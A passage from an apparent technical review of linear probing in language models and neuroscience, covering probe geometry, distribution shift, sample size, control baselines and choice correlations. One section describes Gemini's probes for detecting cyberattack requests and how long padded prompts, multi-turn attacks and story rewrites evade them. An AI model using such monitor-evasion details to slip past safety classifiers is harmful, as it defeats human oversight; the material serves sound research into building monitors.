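The difference of means had the larger effect in every row, although the two kinds of probe classified these statements about equally well. When the push was meant to make the 70B model call true statements false, logistic regression had a slightly larger effect in two of the four cases. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of a push's direction from the effect of its size, because Marks and Tegmark scaled each push so that the probe's own score would move from the average false statement to the average true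 one. For logistic regression, the length of the push is therefore the length of Δμ multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them, which would be less than half the length of Δμ in the two-unit example.

The difference of means is the pattern of a concept only if nothing else differs between the classes. In the earlier example of co-occurring concepts, where B is present in 70% of inputs with A and 30% of inputs without it, Δμ contains A's direction plus 0.4 times B's, so adding Δμ to an activation also adds some of B. Fel and colleagues avoided this in their main experiments by pasting the same 64 birds onto both kinds of background.

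### When the data change after training

A probe can fit its training data perfectly and become mismatched later. If the new data have signal direction Δμ* and covariance Σ*, the old weights achieve

d′ = wᵀΔμ* / √(wᵀΣ*w)

A negative d′ means that the probe ranks the classes in reverse. A change that moves both classes equally does not affect d′ but can put the threshold in the wrong place.

Efficient probes can be fragile under such changes. If the correlation in the two-unit example disappears, the previously optimal probe has a d′ of 0.51, compared with 1.12 for the difference of means. The old probe still subtracts unit 2, although there is no shared noise left to cancel. Marks and Tegmark therefore used the whitened difference of means only on test data from the same dataset as the training data, and the plain version elsewhere. On the two larger models, the plain version generalised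 about as well as logistic regression.

Some changes in Σ are harmless, such as multiplying the whole matrix by a constant, which leaves the best weights the same. In the marmoset recordings, noise correlations grew as the motion signal weakened, but pairs of neurons that were strongly correlated in one condition tended to be strongly correlated in the others. Decoders trained only on the strongest motion did as well at every motion strength as decoders trained for that strength.

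A probe may score lower on new data because it was fitted to different statistics, or because the new data is less informative about the concept. Training a second probe on the new data helps to tell these apart. If the second probe scores higher than the first, the layer contained information that the old weights or threshold missed.

### Truth probes and the word "not"

Truth probes, which are among the most studied probes, can rank true and false statements in reverse when the statements are negated. Levinstein and Herrmann found that earlier truth probes failed on statements containing "not". Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained linear probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 on, the probes were nearly perfect on new statements of this kind. On negated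 statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, so they ranked almost every false statement above the true ones. Reversing the sign of the score would have recovered the correct ranking, so the information was present in those layers' activations.

The geometry is that of the earlier exclusive-or example, with "not" as the concept that never varied in training. Let g be the part of the truth signal that is the same with and without "not", and p the part that changes sign. If g and p are perpendicular and other variation is equal in all directions, a probe trained on affirmative statements keeps this share of its separation on negated ones:

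(|g|² − |p|²) / (|g|² + |p|²)

At layer 7, Poulis and colleagues found that the sign-changing direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction about 10%. Using these shares as the squared lengths gives −0.58, a strong reversal. At layer 12, each direction explained about 33%, so the two parts should cancel. In the middle layers, the general direction became the larger of the two, and the probes began to work on negated statements.

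Marks and Tegmark had seen the same progression in LLaMA-2-13B. The directions separating true from false were opposite for affirmative and negated statements in early layers, then perpendicular, and finally aligned. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the early signal represents something like close association, as between "Paris" and "France". That association accompanies truth in "Paris is in France" but falsehood in "Paris is not in France". Model size also mattered, since the directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" were opposite in the 13B model but shared in the 70B model.

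*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) likewise proposes that generalisation to negation depends more on the language model than on the probe. The paper counts any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a lenient criterion.

Training on statements together with their opposites removes much of the mismatch. In a balanced mixture, p cancels from the difference of means and becomes within-class variation, which a good probe avoids. Marks and Tegmark found that adding negated city statements improved average accuracy on other datasets, mainly through better results on negated translations. Probes trained on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements together exceeded 95% accuracy on statements about Spanish words in both larger models. But directions from this second mixture had less effect on the 13B model's answers than directions from "larger than" alone (see the table of interventions). Marks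 and Tegmark call this surprising and do not explain it.

Choosing a different layer is a remedy that takes less work, but accuracy on the training distribution is no guide to which layer to use. Poulis and colleagues' probes were almost perfect on that distribution both at layer 4 and in the middle of the network, and the difference between them appeared only on negated statements.

### Gemini probes in long contexts

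Google DeepMind encountered a different kind of mismatch when it built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, using mostly short prompts. They then tested the probes on prompts padded with computer code to nearly the model's maximum length. The harmless test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

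| Classifier | Attacks missed, short | Attacks missed, long | False alarms, short | False alarms, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.8% |
| Rolling attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
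| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a detection prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The linear probe averages its score over all tokens. If an attack takes up 500 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt, it contributes 1,800 times less to the average than it would in a prompt containing only the attack. Δμ is then close to zero, but the threshold still suits short prompts. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily, but its weights must add up to 1, so many irrelevant tokens can still dilute the important ones.

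Taking a maximum avoids dilution but makes false alarms more likely on long inputs. The MultiMax probe has several parts, each of which keeps only its highest-scoring token. If an ordinary token has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, the chance of a false alarm is 0.1% for 1,000 independent tokens but 59% for 900,000. As a compromise, the rolling attention probe takes weighted averages over ten-token windows, which smooths out isolated high scores, and keeps the highest average.

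Training on long prompts cut the attention probe's missed attacks from 87.9% to 1.3%. The layer and type of probe were the same, so the activations had already contained the information. Part of the original failure may have come from a threshold set too high, since the original probe raised no false alarms on long prompts. However, activations from long prompts do not fit in the accelerators' memory, and handling them made training 22 times as expensive.

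The rolling attention probe came close to these results after training only on short prompts. Its overall error rate, which weights false alarms on ordinary requests most heavily, was 2.64%, compared with 2.38% for the probe trained on long prompts and 6.18% for the averaging linear probe. A design from AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for automated program search, had an error rate of 2.53%. Kramár and colleagues found no statistically significant differences among their best designs, but all of them had clearly lower error rates than the older linear probes.

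Better handling of length did not remove other mismatches. The rolling attention probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. A language model handles some of these changes better but takes far more compute to run on every request. Kramár and colleagues therefore combined the two, using the probe's classification when its score was very high or very low and sending the remaining requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending about 8% of requests to Gemini gave a lower error rate than either classifier alone, though the error bars were wide.

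## How many labelled examples a probe needs

A probe can also have the wrong weights because it learned them from too few examples. The best linear weights, Σ⁻¹Δμ, depend on the true means and covariance, which a researcher can only estimate. For a layer of 4,096 units, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) found in *On the data requirements of probing* that common probing datasets range from hundreds of examples to more than 100,000.

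### Labels that fit by chance

In 1965, Thomas Cover counted how many ways of labelling n points a linear classifier can reproduce without error. The points must be in general position, which means that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent in their d dimensions. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the count by adding one point at a time. Let C(n, d) be the number of separable labellings, using boundaries through the origin. For some labellings of the first n points, a separating boundary can pass exactly through the new point. Nudging that boundary one way or the other gives the new point either label, so one labelling becomes two. There are C(n, d − 1) labellings of this kind, because forcing the boundary through a point uses up one dimension. Every other labelling fixes the new point's label. So

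C(n + 1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d − 1)

which leads to

C(n, d) = 2 × [(n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose d−1)]

Up to n = d, the number of separable labellings equals 2ⁿ, so every labelling is separable. At n = 2d, the sum covers half of the binomial coefficients, so a random labelling is separable half the time. This is why single points have a capacity of 2 in the theory of Wakhloo and colleagues.

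For a layer of 4,096 units, 2d is 8,192 examples (8,194 if the probe also has a threshold). Around that number, the share of random labellings that a linear probe can fit drops sharply, from about 98% for 8,000 examples to about 1% for 8,400. Perfect training accuracy on 5,000 examples is therefore no evidence about the layer, since the probe would have fit random labels just as well.

### The cost of estimating the means and Σ

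Accuracy on held-out examples is informative, but a shortage of training examples lowers it. Wang and Jiang (2017), in *On the dimension effect of regularized linear discriminant analysis*, calculate by how much for the probe S⁻¹(x̄₁ − x̄₀), where S is the covariance estimated from the training data and x̄₁ and x̄₀ are the sample means. Suppose both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance and have equal numbers of examples. If d and n are large and r = d/n is below 1, the accuracy on new data is close to

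Φ( d′²√(1 − r) / (2√(d′² + 4r)) )

When r is close to 0, this is the familiar Φ(d′/2), and as r approaches 1 it falls to 50%.

The 4r in the formula comes from error in the estimated mean difference. In coordinates where within-class variation is equal in every direction, this error has a squared length of about 4d/n. Nearly all of it is perpendicular to the signal, so it adds noise to the score without further separating the classes. The factor √(1 − r) comes from inverting S, which gives too much weight to directions that vary less in the sample than they really do.

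The table applies the formula to 4,096 units with a d′ of 3, for which the best possible accuracy is 93%.

| Training examples | Accuracy if Σ were known exactly | Accuracy with Σ estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 76% | S has no inverse |
| 5,000 | 90% | 71% |
| 8,192 | 91% | 83% |
| 20,000 | 92% | 90% |
| 100,000 | 93% | 93% |

Most of the loss comes from Σ. Vankadaru and colleagues' probe on a whole Llama layer had an r of 0.84 and did worse than probes on 500 random neurons.

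Unequal class sizes can also make a probe less accurate on the smaller class. Suppose only 1,000 of 10,000 training examples have the concept, and the researcher places the threshold halfway between the two estimated mean scores. With the same layer, the probe would correctly classify 91% of inputs without the concept but only 71% of inputs with it. The smaller class has a noisier estimated mean, which shifts the threshold in favour of the larger class. Wang and Jiang give a correction that would bring both figures to about 83%.

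### What a penalty on the weights trades away

The usual remedy is to replace S⁻¹ with (S + λI)⁻¹, as ridge regression does. The matrix S + λI is invertible even when there are fewer examples than units. The change reduces the weight on low-variance directions, where S⁻¹ is least reliable, but those directions may contain the signal or help the probe cancel noise.

Wang and Jiang consider 100 correlated variables and 200 training examples, with the signal along a single eigenvector of Σ and a lowest possible error of 10%. Without a penalty, their formula gives an error of 21% whichever eigenvector carries the signal. With a penalty so large that the probe becomes the difference of means, the error is about 11% if the signal lies along the noisiest eigenvector and 29% if it lies along the least noisy one. In practice, researchers choose the penalty strength λ by testing several values on held-out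 data.

### Why estimated information is too high

Putting the sample means and covariance straight into the formula for d′², without training a probe, gives an estimate that is too high. Kanitscheider and colleagues explain two reasons for this. First, squaring a noisy estimate adds its variance, so if a sample mean has variance σ²/n around a true mean μ, its square averages μ² + σ²/n. Second, inverting a noisy covariance matrix inflates the result further.

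For Gaussian variation, both biases have exact formulas, so the researcher can remove them. With equal classes and n examples in total, Kanitscheider and colleagues' correction becomes

corrected d′² = estimated d′² × (n − d − 3)/(n − 2) − 4d/n

(The conversion to d′² depends on the definition of the difference between stimuli, which *Correction* (2016) fixes without changing any results.)

With 4,096 units and 8,192 examples, the uncorrected estimate of d′² averages 4 when the labels are random, which corresponds to a d′ of 2 and an apparent accuracy of 84%. When the true d′² is 9, the uncorrected estimate averages 22 and the corrected estimate averages 9. The trained probe's separation on new data corresponds to a d′² of only 3.7.

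Held-out decoding underestimates the information when there are too few trials. In Kanitscheider and colleagues' simulations of 50 neurons, a decoder needed about 25 times as many trials as neurons to recover 90% of the true information. With 250 trials per stimulus, the decoder's estimate had an error of 24%, compared with 11% for the corrected formula. They also tested both methods on 52 units in a macaque's visual cortex. For one pair of orientations, the decoder's scores on training and held-out data still differed by 18% after 900 trials per stimulus, while the corrected estimate was within 10% of its final value after 100 trials.

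The correction needs more examples than units, and it can fail when the variation is far from Gaussian, such as when neurons rarely fire. Kafashan and colleagues used corrected estimates to plot information against population size. They fitted the gain from each added neuron because successive totals share most of their data and so most of their errors.

### Random labels as a control

With enough labels, a flexible probe can learn a task that the network never learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure this ability by giving the probe an arbitrary task. They worked with ELMo, an early language model, and probes for parts of speech. In the control task, every word gets a random tag that it keeps wherever it occurs, so a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's tag. If each occurrence had its own random tag, no probe could beat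 chance on new text. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained a tenth of a point on the real task and more than 20 points on the arbitrary one. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity for parts of speech, since a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a separate label for each word. Dropout, the most popular way to regularize probes, did not reliably raise selectivity.

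The control should match the shortcut a researcher is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by using position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC on one model and 0.26 on the other.

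One weakness of control tasks is that a probe may do well on them because of information in the layer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74% on random tags, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, although other tests indicated the opposite. The paper's explanation is that random tags do not guarantee an absence of relevant information. The tags depend only on the word, so a layer that identifies words clearly makes the control easier. This fits Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers, in which ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy on parts of speech than its second but lower selectivity, perhaps because word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

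Pimentel and colleagues, who favour the most powerful probe available, object to the penalty. They argue that knowing a language involves memorising words, so a criterion that favours probes with less capacity to memorise is artificial. But a probe that can memorise 93% of arbitrary tags is a poor tool for finding out what a layer makes easy to read, whatever the source of its success.

### Counting the bits

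Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. Suppose that two people both have the activations but only one has the labels. How many bits must that person send for the other to reconstruct them? In the version called online coding, the sender transmits the first t₁ labels without a probe, at log₂K bits each for K classes. Both people then train the same probe on those labels, and the sender uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. The total is

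t₁ log₂K − the sum of log₂ p(label) over all later labels

where p is the probability that the latest probe gave to the true label. A probe that learns from few examples starts compressing early, so the total is small.

On ELMo's word embeddings, a nonlinear probe was more accurate on Hewitt and Liang's random tags (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%). But the random tags had a longer description length, taking 302 kilobits to transmit compared with 173 for the real ones. Across ten probe designs, accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly eight times, while description length ranked them correctly every time. Description length is therefore less sensitive to the choice of probe, but it still depends on what the layer makes easy to learn, so the objection about word identity still applies.

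### Untrained networks

Another control keeps the labels but replaces the network with one that has random weights. Probes can still do surprisingly well on such a network, because it preserves much of its input. Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above the word embeddings with random matrices. In the first layer, probe accuracy on parts of speech fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the description length rose from 192 to 294 kilobits.

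*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. The 2025 paper reports a similar result for BERT, an early language model, with random weights. Across 300 film reviews, many components of its activations correlated "significantly" with sentiment, and a probe classified the reviews better than chance.

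A correction for multiple tests removes the false correlations. For probes, the paper proposes comparing the trained network with B random versions of it:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With B = 100, probes for sentiment beat chance at every layer of the trained BERT, but they did not score significantly better than probes on random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech did so only at the middle layers. In a small model called Pythia-160m, the word embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45 for the coordinates of places. Random layers on top lowered this to 0.38, and the trained model scored clearly above that. The random network thus serves as a baseline, similar to Garg's text-only floor.

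The sentiment result is weaker evidence than it looks. BERT's layers have 768 units and each probe had 900 training sentences, so r was 0.85. At that ratio, a probe without a penalty would score only 69% on a layer with a d′ of 3. Trained and random networks may have looked alike partly because the probes had too little data to exploit the difference. A random baseline also shares the weakness of control tasks. The paper warns that the layers that failed the part-of-speech test still contain part-of-speech information, since much of it is already in the word embeddings.

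More broadly, it proposes treating every explanation of a network as a statistical estimate, with a stated question, a measure of uncertainty and an explicit alternative to rule out. Possible alternatives include random weights, shuffled labels, partly trained networks and random rotations of the activations. The choice has to suit the claim. For example, a rotation doesn't change the score of an ordinary linear probe, so it can test only claims about individual units.

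Uncertainty also depends on the size of the test set. Zhu and colleagues use the gap between two probes' scores in a pilot study to estimate how much data is needed to compare them. They check these estimates with a power analysis, which calculates how often an experiment of a given size would detect a real difference. Suppose only the first probe is right on 5.5% of inputs, and only the second is right on another 4.5%. Detecting this one-point difference in accuracy 80% of the time takes about 7,800 test inputs.

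### Too few examples or a low ceiling

A low score on held-out data can mean that the layer has little readable information about the concept, or that the probe had too few examples to find it. Pimentel and colleagues report an example of the second case. In six of eleven languages, their estimate of the information about parts of speech was lower for BERT's activations than for fixed word vectors. In theory, the activations have at least as much of this information as the word vectors, because the activations identify the word. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the lower estimates to finite training data.

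A learning curve, which plots the held-out score against the number of training examples, helps to separate the two explanations. Suppose two probes both score 83% with 8,192 examples, but one uses 4,096 units with a d′ of 3 and the other uses 200 units with a d′ of 1.95. Doubling the data would raise the first to 89% and leave the second at 83%. The training score usually starts too high and converges with the held-out score as the data grow, so plotting both roughly brackets the score the probe would reach with unlimited data.

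Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, measured how the performance of probes on the language model Gemma-3-27B-IT changed with the number of training examples, using 10 to 590 conversations written by other models. When those models had descriptions of the test data, probes for high-stakes situations stopped improving at 110 to 170 examples. Probes for whether a reply followed the user's instruction needed at least 350, and some were still improving at 590. These numbers are far below the number of units in the layer. The probes used weight decay and early stopping, which presumably kept them from relying on low-variance directions that could not be estimated from so few examples.

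The concepts differed mainly in how well a probe trained on one kind of example worked on other kinds. A probe trained on one kind of high-stakes conversation had an AUROC of 0.98 on the other kinds, compared with 0.80 for instruction-following. Within a single kind, such as unjustified refusals, about ten examples produced half of the eventual gain for every concept.

Checkervarty also measured a ceiling for each concept by training the same type of probe on examples from the test distribution that were not used for testing. The ceiling was about 0.98 for all three concepts. But when the writers knew only the definition of instruction-following, the probe reached just 0.71 with 590 examples. If a curve levels off at a score like this, it shows the limit of that training data, and the layer's limit may be much higher.

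## How neuroscience tests whether decodable information is used

An experimenter's decoder can extract information that no later part of the brain uses. The decoder has access to every recorded neuron and is trained on labelled trials only to recover the stimulus. An animal has to learn from rewards how to combine signals from the same neurons, which it also needs for other things.

### Neurons that outperform the mouse

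Stringer, Michaelos and colleagues (2021), in *High precision coding in visual cortex*, recorded up to 50,000 neurons at once in mice viewing striped images. A linear decoder could distinguish orientations 0.35° apart using V1 responses, and 0.37° apart using responses in higher visual areas. Mice tested by another laboratory needed a difference of about 29°, roughly 83 times the V1 threshold. Linear information scales with the inverse square of the threshold, so if both thresholds refer to the same accuracy, a mouse relying on V1 would be using about one seven-thousandth of the linear information there.

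Both thresholds vary between experiments. The neural threshold falls as experimenters record more neurons, and it was 15° for faint moving patterns in Kafashan and colleagues' recordings of about 330 neurons. *Noisy solo neurons show consistency in groups* (2021), a report from Janelia, the institute where Stringer works, mentions other studies in which neurons and behaviour agreed more closely. Marius Pachitariu, who led the project with Stringer, suspects that those studies recorded too few neurons to measure finer differences. Behavioural thresholds were between 47° and 50° in *Broadband visual stimuli improve neuronal representation and sensory perception*. But in *First spikes in visual cortex enable perceptual discrimination*, three mice that had learned to distinguish orientations 45° apart later learned to distinguish orientations 15° apart with 90% accuracy.

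Limited training therefore explains part of the gap, but probably not most of it. Stringer and colleagues' decoder distinguished 45° from 46° on 95% of test trials. If the noise is Gaussian and each judgement concerns one image, this accuracy corresponds to a d′ of 3.3 for a one-degree difference. The retrained mice had a d′ of about 2.6 for a 15-degree difference, or 0.17 per degree, which is still 19 times lower.

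Stringer and colleagues conclude that the limit on mice's visual discrimination lies in how later brain areas decode V1. In a discrimination task, variability in V1 did not explain variability in the mice's behaviour, and activity related to behaviour arose in a network of non-sensory areas.

A decoder may also use information that the animal lacks. Panzeri, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Cracking the Neural Code for Sensory Perception*, give the example of a neuron that spikes earlier for one stimulus than for another. The experimenter can measure the delay because they know when the stimulus appeared, but a downstream brain area cannot measure it without an independent record of that time.

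Mice may have little use for the difference between 45° and 46°. Shin (2026) argues in *The neural code of perceptual inference* that the goal of perception is to infer the causes of sensory input, which often means treating different inputs alike. On this view, discriminability is a one-sided measure of a neural code. Stringer and colleagues also point out that the brain may use the precise information as a first step in another computation. Comparing thresholds shows only that the information is missing from the behaviour, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

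### Choice correlations

More can be learned from trials on which the stimulus stays the same but the animal's decision varies. The choice correlation of neuron k is the correlation, across such trials, between its response r_k and the animal's estimate ŝ of the stimulus:

C_k = Corr(r_k, ŝ | s)

Many experiments record only a choice between two options. Researchers then report choice probability, which is closely related to choice correlation and can be converted into it.

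If the estimate is a weighted sum of the responses, with weights w, then

C_k = (Σw)_k / (σ_k √(wᵀΣw))

where σ_k is the neuron's standard deviation. For the best weights, Σ⁻¹Δμ, the product Σw is simply Δμ, and the formula becomes

C_k = (Δμ_k / σ_k) / √(ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ) = d′_k / d′

Here d′_k is the discriminability from neuron k alone, and d′ is the animal's discriminability, measured from its behaviour. If the animal decodes optimally, a neuron with a tenth of the animal's d′ should have a choice correlation of 0.1. As Yang and colleagues note, experimenters can test this prediction by recording neurons one at a time. Comparing the whole population's d′ with the animal's would require recording most of the relevant neurons together.

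A neuron's choice correlation depends on Σw rather than on its own weight, so a neuron the animal ignores can have a high choice correlation if it shares noise with neurons the animal uses. In the earlier example, two units have a correlation of 0.9, and the stimulus shifts the first by 1 and the second by 0.5.

| How the animal reads the neurons | Behavioural d′ | Choice correlation, neuron 1 | Choice correlation, neuron 2 |
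|---|---|---|---|
| With the best weights (0.55, −0.40) | 1.36 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| Neuron 1 only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Neuron 2 is more strongly correlated with the choice when the animal ignores it. If the stimulus did not affect neuron 2, the best readout would still use it to cancel noise, but its choice correlation would be zero. Comparing a neuron's choice correlation with the value predicted for an optimal readout is therefore more informative than looking at the raw value. An animal that reads only neuron 1 has a d′ of 1, so the prediction for neuron 2 is 0.5. The actual value is 0.9, so the readout is not optimal.

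Noise that enters after the readout instead lowers choice correlations. If the brain read V1 with the best weights and later stages then added noise, each choice correlation would equal the optimal prediction multiplied by the share of V1's information that survives. With a share of one seven-thousandth, choice correlations in V1 would be too small to detect. This fits Stringer and colleagues' finding that V1 did not explain variability in behaviour.

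Yang and colleagues extended the prediction to nonlinear functions of the responses, such as the product of two responses. They applied it to V1 recordings from monkeys that judged which distribution an oriented pattern came from, and the data were consistent with near-optimal nonlinear decoding. However, a match with the prediction is not conclusive, because Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues point out that feedback from an animal's decision to a sensory area can by itself produce choice correlations of the predicted size.

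### Two motion areas

Choice correlations can also conflict with the effects of switching an area off. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues analysed experiments in which monkeys judged whether they were moving to the left or right of straight ahead. Either a platform moved the monkey, or a screen showed the visual motion that such a movement would produce. The recordings came from 129 neurons in the dorsal medial superior temporal area (MSTd) and 88 in the ventral intraparietal area (VIP).

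Single neurons in VIP and MSTd were about equally sensitive to heading, but those in VIP had higher choice correlations. Yet inactivating VIP with the drug muscimol did not significantly change the monkeys' thresholds, while inactivating MSTd clearly worsened them. The researchers then injected muscimol in another monkey, at VIP sites where neurons had high choice correlations, and got a similar result.

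In the platform experiment, choice correlations in MSTd were on average 1.11 times the optimal prediction, which is not significantly different from 1. In VIP they were 2.37 times the prediction, too high for an optimal readout. To explain this, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues treat the monkey's judgement as a weighted average of two estimates, one from each area. If MSTd has weight a and VIP has weight 1 − a, the variance of the judgement is

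a²ε_M + (1 − a)²ε_V + 2a(1 − a)ε_MV

where ε_M and ε_V are the error variances of the two estimates and ε_MV is their covariance. The threshold is the square root of this variance, and inactivating VIP sets a to 1.

Two models of the noise fit the data. In the extensive model, information grows with the number of neurons, and the two areas share almost no noise. In the limited model, information-limiting correlations impose a ceiling on information, and the areas share some of this noise. The thresholds in the table follow from the variances that Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues estimated for the platform experiment.

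| | Extensive model | Limited model |
|---|---|---|
| Size of MSTd's weight relative to VIP's | 0.8 | 14 |
| Optimal relative size | 2.8 | 9 |
| Threshold with both areas | 4.1° | 2.2° |
| Threshold without VIP | 3.9° | 2.2° |
| Threshold without MSTd | 6.7° | 6.2° |
| Share of available information used | Below 1% for 1,000 neurons | About 80% |

In the extensive model, the monkey relies on VIP too much. Inactivating VIP makes it rely on VIP too little, and the two errors happen to impair performance about equally. An area may therefore contribute to the behaviour even when inactivating it has no effect. In the limited model, the monkey barely uses VIP, whose neurons correlate with the choice mainly because they share noise with MSTd. Even if VIP had no weight, its choice correlations would be ε_MV/ε_M = 10/5 = 2 times the optimal prediction.

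Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues consider the limited model much more likely. A brain that discarded over 99% of its information could improve enormously, but people and monkeys usually stop improving at such tasks within a few weeks. Stringer and colleagues' later results weaken this argument somewhat, since even well-trained mice seem to use only a tiny share of the information in V1.

Graded inactivation of VIP could distinguish between the models. The extensive model predicts that performance would first improve, with the threshold falling to about 3.4° when VIP's contribution was about a quarter of normal. The limited model predicts almost no change. Both models predict a somewhat larger deficit without MSTd than the monkeys showed, so a third area may also contribute.

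A deficit after inactivation is ambiguous too, because inactivating an area can harm performance whether or not the area supplies the sensory information for the decision. Panzeri and Harvey's team call areas that supply this information instructive, and areas that affect performance without supplying it, for example by controlling attention, permissive.

### Intersection information

A neural response may predict both the stimulus and the animal's choice for unrelated reasons. Panzeri and colleagues therefore propose that experimenters look for neural features carrying sensory information that the animal uses to choose. Pica, Piasini and colleagues (2017) introduced a measure of this information in bits, called intersection information, in *Quantifying how much sensory information in a neural code is relevant*.

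Their measure builds on shared information. For a stimulus S, a response R and a choice C, the shared information SI(C:{S;R}) is the information about the choice that either the stimulus or the response would provide on its own. Pica and colleagues calculate it as the largest value of

I(S:R) − I(S:R | C)

over all joint distributions that preserve the observed relation between S and C and between R and C. Intersection information is then

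I_II(S; R; C) = min{ SI(C:{S;R}), SI(S:{R;C}) }

The second term is the information about the stimulus that the response and the choice share. The minimum is needed because two independent variables can share information about a third, so the first term alone could be positive even when the response is independent of the stimulus. Intersection information never exceeds the mutual information between any two of the three variables.

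Suppose a mouse sees a circle or a square, either red or blue, and is rewarded for going left for red and right for blue. One neuron's spike timing reveals the shape, and its spike count reveals whether the mouse is inclined to go left or right on that trial, whatever it sees. On half of the trials, the mouse follows the colour, using other neurons. On the rest, it follows its inclination. If all the possibilities are equally likely and independent, the neuron's response contains 1 bit about the picture and 0.19 bits about the choice, and the choice contains 0.19 bits about the picture. The intersection information is still zero, because the response's information about the picture is only about its shape, while the choice's is only about its colour.

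In real recordings, intersection information can separate codes that look equally informative. Pica and colleagues analysed 299 neurons in the somatosensory cortex of rats that distinguished textures with their whiskers. Spike timing and spike rate contained similar amounts of information about the texture, but intersection information made up about 80% of the timing information and 30% of the rate information. In mice that judged where a sound came from, the share was 24% in auditory cortex and 73% in posterior parietal cortex, with wide margins of error.

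*MINT* (Lorenz, Engel and colleagues, 2025), which presents a software toolbox for such analyses, reports a much higher share than Pica and colleagues' 24%. In the auditory cortex of mice discriminating between tones, intersection information was about 90% of the stimulus information in single neurons. The difference may come from the task or from the choice of neurons, since Lorenz and colleagues analysed groups of 20 neurons selected for encoding task-relevant information.

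The gap between stimulus information and intersection information widened as Lorenz and colleagues combined more neurons. About 23 neurons would be enough to account for the mice's performance based on stimulus information, but about 34 would be needed based on intersection information. Both numbers are extrapolations from groups of at most 20 neurons. For most pairs of neurons, the boundary that best separated the stimuli was at a small angle to the boundary that best separated the choices. Lorenz and colleagues attribute the imperfect readout to this misalignment, a form of decoder mismatch.

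### When the readout changes and the code does not

The same measure can show whether a bias arises in how the brain encodes evidence or in how it uses it. Park, Arazi and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex*, measured brain activity with magnetoencephalography, which records magnetic fields outside the head. Thirty people watched a disc appear in twelve positions, one after another, and estimated the average position of the source. After six positions, they either judged whether the source lay to the left or right of a line, or received a cue that was correct 75% of the time.

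The next two positions influenced the final estimate more if they agreed with the earlier judgement or cue. Activity in visual areas of the parietal cortex contained no more information about positions that agreed than about those that disagreed, but intersection information was higher for those that agreed. People with a larger difference in intersection information also tended to have more biased estimates.

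The data favoured no difference in encoding by almost 5 to 1 after a cue, but by less than 3 to 1 after a judgement. Park and colleagues averaged the information over separate components of the activity, so they could have missed a difference that appears only when the components are combined.

Park and colleagues describe intersection information as a correlational measure, and Pica and colleagues warn that it cannot distinguish a response that causes the choice from one that only correlates with the cause. Suppose, in the earlier example, that the neuron's spike timing reveals colour instead of shape, but the mouse still gets the colour from other neurons. The intersection information rises from zero to 0.19 bits, which is all the information the choice contains about the picture, even though the mouse does not use this neuron's timing.

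Panzeri and colleagues therefore propose using recordings to identify candidate features, then manipulating those features while the animal performs the task, for example by controlling neurons with light.

### The decoder's dictum

In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2019) argue that the "decoder's dictum" is false. This is their name for the principle that if a decoder can read information from neural activity, this is strong evidence that the activity represents that information.

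As with the ripe apples in the earlier example, the researcher may not know which difference between the classes a decoder uses. Decoders can read the orientation of stripes from brain scans of V1, but neuroscientists have long disagreed about whether the signal comes from fine columns of similarly tuned neurons or from coarser patterns across the area. They also object to the usual argument for linear decoders, which is that a later neuron could compute a similar weighted sum, because this does not show that any neuron does so. Ritchie and colleagues recommend connecting decoders to behaviour more closely, for instance by testing whether people respond faster when their brain activity lies further from a decoder's boundary.

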